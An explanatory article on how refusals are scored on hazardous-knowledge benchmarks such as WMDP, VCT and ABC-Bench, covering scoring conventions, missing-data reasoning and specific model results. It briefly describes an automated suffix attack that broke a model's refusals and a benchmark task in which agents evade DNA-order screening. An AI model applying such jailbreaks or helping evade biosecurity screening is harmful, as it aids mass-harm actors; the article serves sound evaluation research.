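# How refusals are scored on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

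## What hazard-knowledge tests measure and what happens when a model declines

A hazard-knowledge benchmark is a set of questions that measures how much a language model knows that would help someone cause mass harm, usually in biology, chemistry or computer security. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these benchmarks on new models and treat a higher score as a sign of higher risk. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice because a program can mark the answers without an expert.

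Marking is simple when the model picks an option. But developers also train their models to turn down requests that look dangerous, and an exam question about a dangerous virus can look like such a request. A response counts as a refusal if the model declines to answer on safety grounds or the provider's safety filter blocks the answer. A refusal contains no answer to mark, so the evaluator has to decide how to score it. That decision can greatly affect a model's score. SecureBio, which builds biosecurity tests for AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on one of its tests.

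### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers worked from threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take. For example, the cybersecurity questions cover an attack from gathering information about a target to what the attacker does after breaking in.

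The test is called a "proxy" because its questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or forms a part of it. A public list of the most dangerous facts would itself help attackers, so the writers avoided asking for those facts and removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish to check whether the public questions were a fair stand-in. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on both sets. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one of the three subjects.

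Li and colleagues built WMDP to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model holds and to check whether unlearning, the practice of altering a trained model so that it loses a body of knowledge, has removed it. Most existing tests of dangerous capabilities were private, so outside researchers couldn't use them. Each covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score left many others unexamined. There was no public test for unlearning. Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, which lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score on WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

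An item looks like an ordinary exam question. The prompt names the subject, gives the question and four lettered options, and stops at the point where the answer should go. Here is the form with a harmless invented question:

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about baking.
>
> Which gas makes bread dough rise when yeast ferments sugar?
>
> A. Oxygen
> B. Carbon dioxide
> C. Nitrogen
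> D. Hydrogen
>
> Answer:

The correct response is the single letter B. Random guessing would get 25% of such questions right, and Zephyr-7B scored not far above that after unlearning.

### Later tests with several correct options

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, found that WMDP was one of the three public benchmarks AI companies used most often to assess biological risk. Many of its questions seemed to them closer to a science quiz than to laboratory work, and the leading models were already scoring near the maximum. They considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative.

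VCT covers practical laboratory work with viruses, especially troubleshooting failed experiments. It had 322 questions, many with images, when SecureBio used it in April 2026, and a July 2026 revision has 279. Two text-only tests are modeled on VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists both as non-public.

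All three are multiple-response tests, in which several options can be correct. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results on all three for a range of open models, describes questions with four to ten statements, where a response earns its point only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right set once in 16 attempts with four statements, and once in 1,024 with ten. The chance level is therefore between about 6% and 0.1%, depending on the mix of questions, compared with 25% on a test with four options and one correct answer. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, so a score of 50%, which would be middling on WMDP, is far above the expert average on VCT.

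### Why errors make a model look safer

An error that lowers a model's score on a hazard-knowledge benchmark makes the model look safer. This can happen when a marking program overlooks correct answers or when a refusal is counted as a mistake. On an ordinary exam such as MMLU, a lower score makes the model look worse, so its developer has a strong reason to find the error. Developers lack that reason on a hazard-knowledge benchmark, and may even have a reason not to look. Ho and Berg note that companies could be tempted to under-report or under-test biological capabilities, since a worrying result brings extra safety requirements.

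This problem is more serious because arguments for safety rely mostly on low scores. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg interpret biological benchmarks similarly, treating a poor result as a good sign about risk and a strong one as highly ambiguous. Both interpretations assume that a low score comes from ignorance, but a model with all the relevant knowledge can also score low by refusing to answer.

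### What a model knows and what it will tell a user

Evaluators use scores to determine both what knowledge a model has and what it will tell a user who asks. A refusal is direct evidence of what the model will tell users but very little evidence of what knowledge it has, since a model can decline a question whether or not it could have answered correctly.

Li and colleagues noted that after unlearning, a model "may still retain hazardous knowledge, but refuse to answer", so a low score alone would not show that the knowledge was gone. They therefore also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from the model's internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than random guessing, which suggests that the knowledge had become hard to reach and that the model was not merely refusing to answer.

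The WMDP paper also reports a direct attempt to break through refusals. Yi-34B, an open model that scored 75.3% on the WMDP biology questions, refused to answer one biology question and one cyber question when they were reworded as open requests. An automated attack, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, got the model to comply with both within 50 search steps. On the version that had gone through unlearning, the same attack produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two prompts are more an illustration than a measurement, and the replies printed in the paper are only the general opening lines of an answer. They show that the model stopped refusing, but they show less about how much expert knowledge it had.

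Whether a model's knowledge or its refusals matter more depends on who is likely to use the model and how. For an ordinary customer of a hosted service, refusals limit what the model provides. Someone who can trick the model into complying, or retrain it on their own data, may be able to get past the refusals, and then the model's knowledge is the limit.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model's knowledge and its safeguards separately, and neither set of results could have been inferred from the other. SecureBio tested the knowledge of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. On three of the four knowledge benchmarks, it scored higher than every model SecureBio had previously tested. SecureBio tested the safeguards after the limited release with BioTIER, a set of prompts that mixes requests a model should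 refuse with requests it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones.

### What can come back instead of a letter

In its April 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio sorts refusals by their source. In a model refusal, the model writes that it will not help. In a filter block, a separate classifier run by the provider stops the exchange, often based on the question alone, so the model may never have had a chance to answer. Whether a block occurs depends on how the provider has set the filter.

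*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, tested models on multi-step research tasks and found that blocks by the provider's filters outnumbered the models' own refusals in most of the set-ups tested. GPT-5.5 was blocked on 40% of the routine tasks. These were not multiple-choice questions, for which the proportions may well differ. Still, the finding means that the same model can show very different refusal rates depending on the kind of access an evaluator has. SecureBio had this problem with BioTIER. Its figure for the older GPT-5.4 included the provider's filters, its figure for the pre-release GPT-5.5 did not, and it drew no firm conclusion about how well the newer model would refuse once deployed.

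A response can also be partly a refusal and partly an answer. SecureBio counts a response as a model refusal if it answers only in part and cites safety concerns, but some responses in this group were quite useful. On one task in a protein-design test, GPT-5.5 wrote that it could not recommend a tool for the stated purpose, then named several suitable ones. On another task, every run contained a statement of refusal, yet the average score was above zero. On a multiple-choice test, the equivalent would be a warning followed by the correct letter.

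Finally, the marking program cannot read some output, as when models that Reflection AI tested copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template. Evaluators should not confuse this formatting error with a refusal.

### Notation and the four conventions

Let N be the number of questions asked, C the number answered correctly and R the number refused. (An evaluator who runs a test several times can count responses instead of questions.) A response that mixes a refusal with a correct answer could fall under C or under R, and counting it under both would distort the arithmetic. Here it belongs to R only, which is also how SecureBio treated such responses when it calculated accuracy without refusals on the protein-design test. Two ratios follow:

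- The refusal rate is r = R/N, the share of questions refused.
- The refusal-excluded score is a = C/(N − R), the accuracy on the answered questions only. SecureBio calls it refusal-corrected.

Evaluators deal with refusals in four main ways:

- **Counting refusals as wrong** gives the count-as-wrong score, C/N, in which refused questions stay in the denominator and earn no credit.
- **Excluding refusals** gives the refusal-excluded score a.
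- **Forcing a choice** gives the forced-choice score, for which the evaluator takes as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, whatever it would have written, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP.
- **Reporting refusals separately** means publishing r as a number of its own.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, refuses 200 and answers 600 correctly. Its refusal rate is 20%, its count-as-wrong score is 60% (600/1,000) and its refusal-excluded score is 75% (600/800). The forced-choice score cannot be calculated from these counts, because it also depends on which letters the model would have favoured on the 200 questions it refused.

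## Counting refusals as wrong answers

The count-as-wrong score, which gives a refusal the same zero as a mistake, is the product of two quantities:

C/N = (N − R)/N × C/(N − R) = (1 − r)a

When refusals count as wrong answers, a model's score is the share of questions it answered multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. A model that refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and answers 600 correctly scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A model that answers every question and gets 60% right has the same score, even though it is less accurate on the questions it answers. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart.

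When refusals count as wrong answers, a model's score is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. The same refusal rate therefore takes more points off the score of a more knowledgeable model. If accuracy on the answered questions stays the same, each extra percentage point of refusals lowers the score by 0.9 points when that accuracy is 90%, but by only 0.3 points when it is 30%.

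### From a written reply to a score

An evaluator can get this score by letting the model write a reply and having a program look for the answer in it:

1. The program sends the question and its lettered options, with an instruction on how to set out the answer.
2. The model writes a reply.
3. The program searches the reply for a letter in the expected place, for example after the word "ANSWER".
4. If the letter matches the key, the program gives one point. Otherwise it gives zero, including when it finds no letter.
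5. The program divides the points by the number of questions asked.

The scoring program doesn't check for refusals. "I can't help with that" scores zero because it has no answer letter in the required place. An empty reply, a reply that breaks off halfway and a correct answer in the wrong format score zero for the same reason. A warning followed by the correct letter gets the full point, even though it counts as a refusal (R) and not a correct answer (C), so the program's score can be slightly higher than C/N.

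*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), a study of multiple-choice testing, shows that the same model can get different scores depending on whether the evaluator identifies the chosen letter with pattern matching, answer probabilities, a specialised extraction tool or human readers. Some software records which replies it could not read. The scorer in LatticeFlow's *String Equality (Multiple Choice)*, part of a commercial testing product, compares the first character of the reply with the key. It marks a reply that matches no option as incorrect but also labels it "INVALID", so an evaluator can count these replies later, though they would still have to separate the refusals from the formatting errors.

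### What Inspect does by default

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made benchmarks, including WMDP, for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations. The prompt in the task's documentation, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, tells the model to respond with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. The documentation describes the score as "a simple accuracy", lists no task parameters and does not mention refusals.

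To find out what happens to a refusal, one has to look at the general rules of the framework. In UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a question can end in one of three ways:

- The program reaches a verdict on the model's reply, and the question counts in the denominator.
- Something breaks during scoring, and the question gets no score.
- The program cannot reach a verdict, for example because a second model acting as grader returned nonsense, and the question drops out of the denominator.

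UK AISI counts refusals as wrong answers. A reply in the wrong format counts as incorrect. An empty reply or a refusal that the program detects may get a separate "no answer" label, but that label also scores zero by default, and the question stays in the denominator.

Inspect's standard component for multiple-choice questions asks for answers in the same "ANSWER" format as the WMDP prompt. UK AISI's *Solvers* tells developers always to pair it with the choice() scorer, which reports accuracy and its standard error, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. The documentation of choice() doesn't say how it scores a reply that contains no letter, but it almost certainly marks a refused WMDP question "incorrect". UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* says that the other text-matching scorers return "incorrect" when they find no match. choice() raises an error only when a question has no options, and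 a refused WMDP question still has its four.

Inspect's version of WMDP therefore counts a refusal as a wrong answer even if the person running the test never chose that rule. UK AISI chose it for evaluations in general, and hazard tests inherit it. An evaluator who wants to score refusals differently has to write a custom scorer.

Evaluators can also easily lose track of how many refusals there were. Inspect has a standard code for marking a reply as a refusal, but only some scorers use it. UK AISI notes that when Inspect averages repeated runs of a question, its default method converts every "no answer" to zero before calculating the accuracy, which erases the label from the result. The replies remain in the logs, so an evaluator can still count the refusals by hand.

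Questions blocked by a provider's filter could be counted as wrong or excluded, depending on how the block is returned. If the filter returns an empty message or a stock apology, Inspect treats it as the model's reply and scores the question zero. If the provider's interface returns an error instead, the question gets no score and is left out of the denominator, provided the evaluator has set Inspect to continue after errors (by default it stops at the first one). A model with 600 correct answers, 200 wrong answers and 200 blocks would score 60% in the first case and 75% in the second, even though its knowledge and what users could get from it would be the same.

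### Reasons for the convention

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the rule and their reasons for it. They tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from their benchmark, which is drawn from Japan's national licensing examinations for 11 health professions. They counted refusals, unreadable replies, technical errors and missing outputs as incorrect. This is stricter than Inspect, where a technical error normally removes the question from the score.

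Counting refusals as wrong answers keeps the denominator fixed, so every model's accuracy refers to the same questions. It also stops models from gaining by declining the difficult ones. Suppose a model answers only the 100 easiest questions out of 1,000 and gets 95 right. Its accuracy is 95% on the questions it answered, but 9.5% if refusals count as wrong. The lower figure describes much better how the model would do on the full test.

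Counting refusals as wrong is practical because the evaluator does not need to detect them. Computing C/N only requires a program that reliably reads answer letters. If refusals were excluded instead, every detection error would change the denominator. A detector can mistake refusals for answers or answers for refusals, particularly when a reply contains both a safety warning and some useful content.

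Counting refusals as wrong also makes sense when the evaluator wants to know what a deployed model gives out. If the test uses the same filters and settings as the public product, C/N is the share of questions to which a user who asks once, in the test's format, gets the right answer. A refusal doesn't give the user the answer, so it should score zero. The score is a poor guide to what someone who can get past the refusals could learn.

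### Cautious on an exam, reassuring on a hazard test

Xun and colleagues call their rule "conservative", which is fair for a licensing exam. Answering the refused questions could not have reduced the model's number of correct answers, so C/N is the lowest score consistent with its replies. A cautious evaluator would rather underrate a medical model, which may leave it unused where it could have helped, than overrate it, which may harm patients.

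A lower score on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark makes a model look safer. Counting refusals as wrong answers gives the lowest possible score, so it risks underestimating what the model knows, which is a more dangerous mistake than overestimating it. A cautious evaluator would want to know how high the score might have been if the model had not refused.

Whether counting refusals as wrong is cautious depends on the evaluator's claim, as an experiment in *JMed48k* shows. Xun and colleagues tested each model on 2,579 questions with and without their images, and used the drop in accuracy when the images were removed to measure how much they helped. Without the images, GPT-5 mini refused 20.3% of the questions, often explaining that the figure was missing. Counting those refusals as wrong lowered its score without images, so the estimated benefit of the images was 23.1 percentage points, compared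 with 12.2 when the refused questions were left out. For GPT-5, which refused 11.2%, the estimates were 22.9 and 17.0 points.

Xun and colleagues kept the strict rule for their main results, again as the most conservative choice, although it gave the largest effect of the methods they compared. They acknowledge that the alternatives better represent how these two models used the images. The strict rule gives a conservative estimate of a model's accuracy, but it did not give a conservative estimate of the difference between two accuracies, and it does not give one of a hazard.

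### Scores below chance

A model that knows nothing about the subject and guesses on every four-option question will score about 25%. If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses every question scores 0%, even if it could have answered all of them correctly. Someone who used these scores to measure knowledge would conclude that the second model knows less than the first.

A score well below chance is therefore a sign that refusals may have been counted as wrong answers. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation on a large test. For example, a model that guesses blindly on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP will score between about 21% and 29% in 19 runs out of 20. If a model scores 10%, refusals are the first thing to check.

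*JMed48k* contains an example, though its refusals were unrelated to safety. On 185 of the questions, the answer options were images, so a model that could not see them could do no better than guess, which would have earned 20.4%. With the images removed, GPT-5 mini scored 8.1%, a shortfall that Xun and colleagues attribute to refusals. Gemma 4 IT 31B, an open model from Google, scored 6.5%. About 22% of its predictions on questions of this kind were empty, and about another 22% were short stock refusals.

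Scores below chance can also have causes other than refusals. On 52 pharmacy questions whose options were drawings of chemical structures, all 19 models scored below the nominal chance level of 16.7%, and the best scored 9.6%. Xun and colleagues think the models chose whatever looked plausible from the wording of the question, which was usually wrong. Some smaller medical models also scored below chance on questions with image options, partly because they favoured certain letters or gave labels that were not among the options. A score below chance rules out blind guessing, but an evaluator has to read the replies to find the cause.

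A model that answers accurately also has to refuse often before a below-chance score gives any warning. On four-option questions, the score (1 − r)a drops below 25% only when the refusal rate r is greater than 1 − 1/(4a), where a is the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. A model with 75% accuracy has to refuse more than two-thirds of the test. If it refuses 58%, it scores 31.5%, almost exactly what Zephyr-7B scored on WMDP biology after Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method. That score was computed from the probabilities of the answer letters, so refusals did not affect it. An evaluator who saw 31% on a generate-and-parse test could not tell whether the model had lost the knowledge or was refusing to answer.

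Blind guessing earns very little on multiple-response tests such as VCT, so a model that refuses nearly every question can score about the same as a model that knows nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on one SecureBio test, so it would have scored below 10% there if refusals were counted as wrong, regardless of what it knew.

### Giving chance credit for omitted answers

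Exam boards have long had a similar problem with candidates who leave questions blank. Of two candidates who know nothing about 20 four-option questions, the one who guesses will gain five points on average over the one who leaves them empty. A known repair is to give each omitted question the credit that a blind guess would earn on average, which is 1/k of a point when there are k options. Applied to refusals, the score becomes:

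(C + R/k)/N

With 600 correct answers and 200 refusals on 1,000 four-option questions, this is (600 + 50)/1,000, or 65%.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of what school pupils know, has treated an omitted multiple-choice question with k options as 1/k of a correct answer in the statistical model behind its results. Other programmes instead deducted points for wrong answers. Until 2016, the SAT, a US college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on a five-option question. On a test of fixed length, both methods put the candidates in the same order. For a candidate who gets C of N questions right and W wrong and omits R, the first method gives C + R/k and the second gives C − W/(k − 1). Since W = N − R − C, the second score equals (k(C + R/k) − N)/(k − 1), which rises and falls with the first.

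Both are fair if a person who leaves a question blank could only have guessed. To test whether this was true of the refusals in their experiment, Xun and colleagues repeated 746 image questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had refused when the images were missing, and told the models to choose their best guess. The models gave a readable answer to 725. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, against a chance level of about 20%. The small excess may reflect partial knowledge or only a rough estimate of chance. Either way, the models had refused mostly because they did not know the answer, so a credit of 1/k would have been close to right.

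They also used the measured accuracies in place of 1/k. GPT-5 mini had refused 20.3% of the questions, and crediting each refusal at 24.5% adds about five points to its score without images. This lowers the estimated benefit of the images from 23.1 to 18.1 points.

A model that gives a safety refusal declines because of the question's subject and may know the answer, so the refusal is no reason to think it would have had to guess. Let g be the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions. If it had answered every question, its score would have been (C + gR)/N, which is r(g − 1/k) higher than the chance-credited score. This gap is zero if the model would have guessed, and it grows with both the refusal rate and g.

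The table shows how counting refusals as wrong answers affects the scores of four invented models on 1,000 four-option questions. The three that refuse would get 75% of any set of questions right if they answered, including the questions they decline.

| Model | Refused | Correct | Count-as-wrong score | With chance credit | If it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and guesses | 0 | 250 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
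| Refuses a fifth | 200 | 600 | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Refuses more than half | 580 | 315 | 31.5% | 46% | 75% |
| Refuses everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The last row is the most troubling because chance credit gives the model that refuses everything the same 25% as the model that knows nothing. A score of 0% would at least make an evaluator look at the replies, but 25% would not stand out in the same way. On a multiple-response question, chance credit is close to zero because a blind guess rarely succeeds.

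Replacing 1/k with a measured value of g would solve the problem, but the evaluator would need answers to the refused questions. Xun and colleagues got such answers by giving their models permission to guess, which worked because the models had declined for lack of information rather than because of the subject. A model that declines on safety grounds may decline again.

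## Leaving refused questions out of the score

An evaluator who has no answers to the refused questions can leave them out of the score. This gives the refusal-excluded score, a = C/(N − R), which is 75% for the model that refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and answers 600 correctly.

As a description of the 800 answered questions, 75% is simply correct. Evaluators usually want more from it. They read it as an estimate of what the model would have scored on all 1,000 questions if it had refused none, and that reading holds only if the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the answered ones. Let g again be the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions. Its score on the full test would have been (1 − r)a + rg, so the refusal-excluded score is off by

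a − [(1 − r)a + rg] = r(a − g)

The score overstates the model's knowledge if g is lower than a and understates it if g is higher. Understating is the more dangerous mistake on a hazard test. The size of the error is the gap between a and g multiplied by the refusal rate r. With a 30-point gap, the score is off by 6 points at a refusal rate of 20% and by 27 points at 90%.

Counting refusals as wrong underestimates the full-test score by rg, where r is the share of questions refused and g is the share of those the model would have answered correctly. Excluding refusals gives a closer estimate whenever g is more than half of a, the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. For a model with 75% accuracy on those questions, exclusion is closer if the model would get more than 37.5% of the refused ones right. This requirement is fairly modest, which is a good reason to prefer exclusion when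 the aim is to measure knowledge.

### When an evaluator can ignore missing answers

A refused question is a case of missing data: the model would have given some answer, right or wrong, and the evaluator never saw it. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made the data go missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three kinds of missing data that come from his work. Applied to refusals, they are:

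- **Missing completely at random.** Every question has the same chance of being refused. An example would be a faulty filter that blocks one request in five whatever its content.
- **Missing at random.** The chance of refusal is the same within groups that the evaluator can identify. A model might refuse most questions about dangerous viruses and few about routine methods, but within each topic its refusals would have nothing to do with whether it knew the answer.
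- **Missing not at random.** The chance of refusal also depends on something the evaluator has not observed, such as whether the model knows the answer.

The refusal-excluded score is a plain average of the remaining answers. In general, such an average is reliable only when answers are missing completely at random. This is unlikely on hazard tests, because safety training and filters are meant to trigger refusals on the most dangerous material.

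If answers are missing at random, the evaluator can correct the score by calculating accuracy for each topic and weighting the topics by their share of the full test. Suppose a test has 500 questions on routine laboratory methods and 500 on dangerous viruses. The model answers all the routine questions and gets 400 right. It refuses 400 of the virus questions and gets 50 of the other 100 right. Its score without the refused questions is 450/600, or 75%, which is too high because five-sixths of the answered questions are routine ones, on which it does better. Weighting the two topics equally, as on the full test, gives (80% + 50%)/2 = 65%.

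That repair still assumes the model would have done as well on the 400 virus questions it refused as on the 100 it answered. If it could only have guessed on the refused questions, with a 25% chance of being right each time, its full score would have been 55%. If it would have got 90% of them right, its full score would have been 81%. The evaluator has the same 600 answers in both cases, so they can't calculate from those answers which is true.

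For data that are missing not at random, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about why they are missing, or testing how much the result changes under different assumptions. The simplest way to do the second is to calculate the extremes. The lowest possible full-test score is C/N, which assumes the model would have got every refused question wrong, and the highest is (C + R)/N, which assumes it would have got them all right. In this example the range is 45% to 85%. The width of the range always equals the refusal rate, so the range is almost useless for a model that refuses 90% of a test.

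### What exam research found about omitted answers

Psychometricians, who study how to measure ability, have argued for decades about how to score blank answers. Lord (1974) held in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters when there are Omitted Responses* that omitted questions "cannot properly be treated as wrong" when estimating ability. He objected that a person who skips a question still had some chance of getting it right, and marking it wrong sets that chance to zero.

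Leaving a refused question out of the score is not necessarily safe. In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) simulated 3,000 people taking a 32-question test, deleted some of the answers, and checked how well different scoring rules recovered the original average ability. The table gives the average error when 30% of answers were missing, in standard deviations of ability.

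| Which answers went missing | Error if omissions count as wrong | Error if omissions are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers equally often | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| 15% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones | −0.38 | +0.45 |
| Only wrong answers | 0.00 | +0.96 |

Each rule works in one extreme case and fails badly in the other. In the middle row, both are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. Pohl and Becker also tested a more elaborate statistical model that treats the tendency to omit questions as a trait of the person. When omissions depended on whether the answer was right, this model did little better than leaving them out. Its results could indicate that the omissions were not random, but not which process had removed the answers.

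In all their simulations, test-takers skipped questions they would have got wrong at least as often as questions they would have got right. This fits school pupils, who mostly skip questions they can't answer. In Italian data from PISA 2012, an international survey of 15-year-olds, Pohl and Becker found that pupils with lower estimated ability in mathematics tended to omit more questions. A model that refuses on safety grounds might instead decline more of the questions it could have answered correctly. The error from leaving refusals out would then be negative, and the error from counting them as wrong would be larger than in any row of the table.

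### Whether models know less or more about what they refuse

Leaving out refused questions could make a model's score too high or too low. The most hazardous questions may also be the most specialised, so a model that refuses them is scored on an easier test. But a model may need to understand a question to recognise that it is dangerous. If it refuses the dangerous questions it understands and attempts the ones it doesn't, its score will understate its knowledge. A filter that reads only the question blocks it without using the model's answer, so the blocked questions may be closer to missing at random, provided that the evaluator can group the questions by topic and difficulty.

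One experiment comes close to testing the assumption directly. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from the WMDP questions and put each question ten times to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They divided the questions into those the model never refused, those it refused one to five times, and those it refused six to ten times. They then restored the options, asked the questions again in a format in which the model almost never refuses, and compared its accuracy across the three groups.

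Accuracy was roughly the same in all of them. In several subject areas, the model did at least as well on the questions it had mostly refused as on those it had never refused. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba that refused much less often, showed a similar pattern. So for these two models on WMDP, g seems close to a, and leaving refused questions out would have done little harm.

It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models. Epifantsev and colleagues found no statistically significant link between refusals and correct answers, but a link could still exist. They also sorted the questions by whether they were refused in the open-ended format, and a model might refuse different questions when it sees the answer options. WMDP is easier than the tests on which leading models refuse most, and those models have had more safety training aimed at biology.

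### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

Leaving refused questions out of the score matters most when some models refuse many questions and others refuse almost none, as in SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's biological content filters were off throughout, so any refusals came from the model itself. SecureBio ran the later version on four knowledge tests, at least ten times each, at its highest reasoning setting.

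Three of the tests, VCT, MBCT and HPCT, are multiple-response. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Graders mark its free-text answers against a list of points they must or must not contain.

| Test | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refusals | Models with a higher refusal-excluded score (share refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None | None |
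| MBCT | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None | Claude Opus 4 (over half) |
| HPCT | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
| WCB | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (about 16% each) |

GPT-5.5 also scored higher than every human expert who had taken the tests, except one who answered only two questions on WCB. Many experts answered only a selection of questions in their own field, so their scores have the same problem to a lesser degree.

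Leaving refused questions out of the score hardly affects GPT-5.5's results on the three multiple-response tests, because it refused almost none of the questions, but it does affect other models' results. Every model that beat GPT-5.5 on any of the four tests refused a much larger share of the questions. If refusals counted as wrong answers, Opus 4 would score far below GPT-5.5 on HPCT. The models that refused more may have been better at the material, or they may have refused questions that would have lowered their averages.

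The results for Opus 4 look suspicious. It was almost a year old by April 2026 and did not beat GPT-5.5 on VCT. Yet it came out ahead on both of the text-only tests modelled on VCT, where it refused most of the questions. The questions it answered may have been easier than the ones it refused, which would explain this well. A real strength in those subjects would also explain it, and the published scores can't rule that out.

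SecureBio warns readers about such scores in its charts. A model that refused more than 25% of a test appears as a semi-transparent point. On the HPCT chart, a warning sign next to the point means the model refused more than 90%. In the text on MBCT, SecureBio ranks GPT-5.5 first among models that answered more than half of the questions and names Opus 4 as the exception.

These marks are useful because they show the doubt about a score next to the score itself. But a faded point doesn't show whether the score is probably too high or too low. The cut-offs also hide large differences, since a model that refused 26% of a test looks the same as one that refused 89%. A model that refused 24% has no mark.

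### How precision falls as refusals rise

Even if a model's refusals were completely random, they would leave fewer answers to average. If n is the number of questions answered, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is approximately

√(a(1 − a)/n)

At 65% accuracy, the standard error is 4.8 points with 100 questions and 15.1 points with 10. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 74% with 100 questions and about 35% to 95% with 10. HPCT has 100 questions, so a model that refuses more than 90% of them is scored on fewer than 10. A model with a true accuracy of 65% would get at least eight out of ten questions right about a quarter of the time, which would put it well above GPT-5.5's 64.7% by luck.

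SecureBio's margin of ±0.2 points for GPT-5.5 on HPCT is far smaller than 4.8, so it presumably describes how much the score varied when the model took the same test repeatedly. The standard error in the formula describes how much the score would vary with a different set of questions of the same kind. More runs reduce the first kind of uncertainty but do little to reduce the second. If Opus 4 answers the same ten questions in each of ten runs, the evaluator has 100 answers but evidence from only ten questions about the subject.

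Moderate refusal rates reduce precision much less. If GPT-5.4 refused the same 35 of 100 HPCT questions each time, the standard error at 65% accuracy on the remaining 65 would be 5.9 points, about one point more than on the full test. The larger worry for GPT-5.4 is which questions it skipped. If it would have done 20 points worse on them than on the rest, its score is 7 points too high (0.35 × 20), and a longer test would not reduce this error.

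### When a model refuses everything

If a model refuses every question, then C = 0 and R = N, and the refusal-excluded score is 0/0, which is undefined. This problem arose in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents, models that can run code and use other tools, on three biology tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent must divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory can order and join together. In Liquid Handling Robot, it must program a laboratory robot. In Screening Evasion, it must get past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders for dangerous sequences. Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task, gave partial credit, and left refused attempts out of the scores.

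The results table gives no Screening Evasion score for four of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, and Claude Opus 4 refused about 90%. The other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.78 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Liu and colleagues write that all the agents they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, but the Screening Evasion scores support this for only four of the eight.

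A missing score is still better than the zero that the three models would have got if refusals counted as wrong, because that zero could be misleading. When SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the version intended for release refused the screening task outright, but a version without refusal training set a new record on it.

Claude Opus 4.6 falls just short of the limit on Fragment Design. It has a perfect score of 1.00 but refused 58% of its attempts, so the score covers fewer than half of them. Sonnet 4.6 refused 50% and Opus 4 refused 52%. All three have a single asterisk because Liu and colleagues set their first warning at 50% refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 28% and has no asterisk, though SecureBio's GPT-5.5 charts would have shown it as a faded point. Several people at SecureBio worked on ABC-Bench, so even one organisation seems to have no fixed rule for how many refusals make a score doubtful.

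### Comparing models on the questions they all answered

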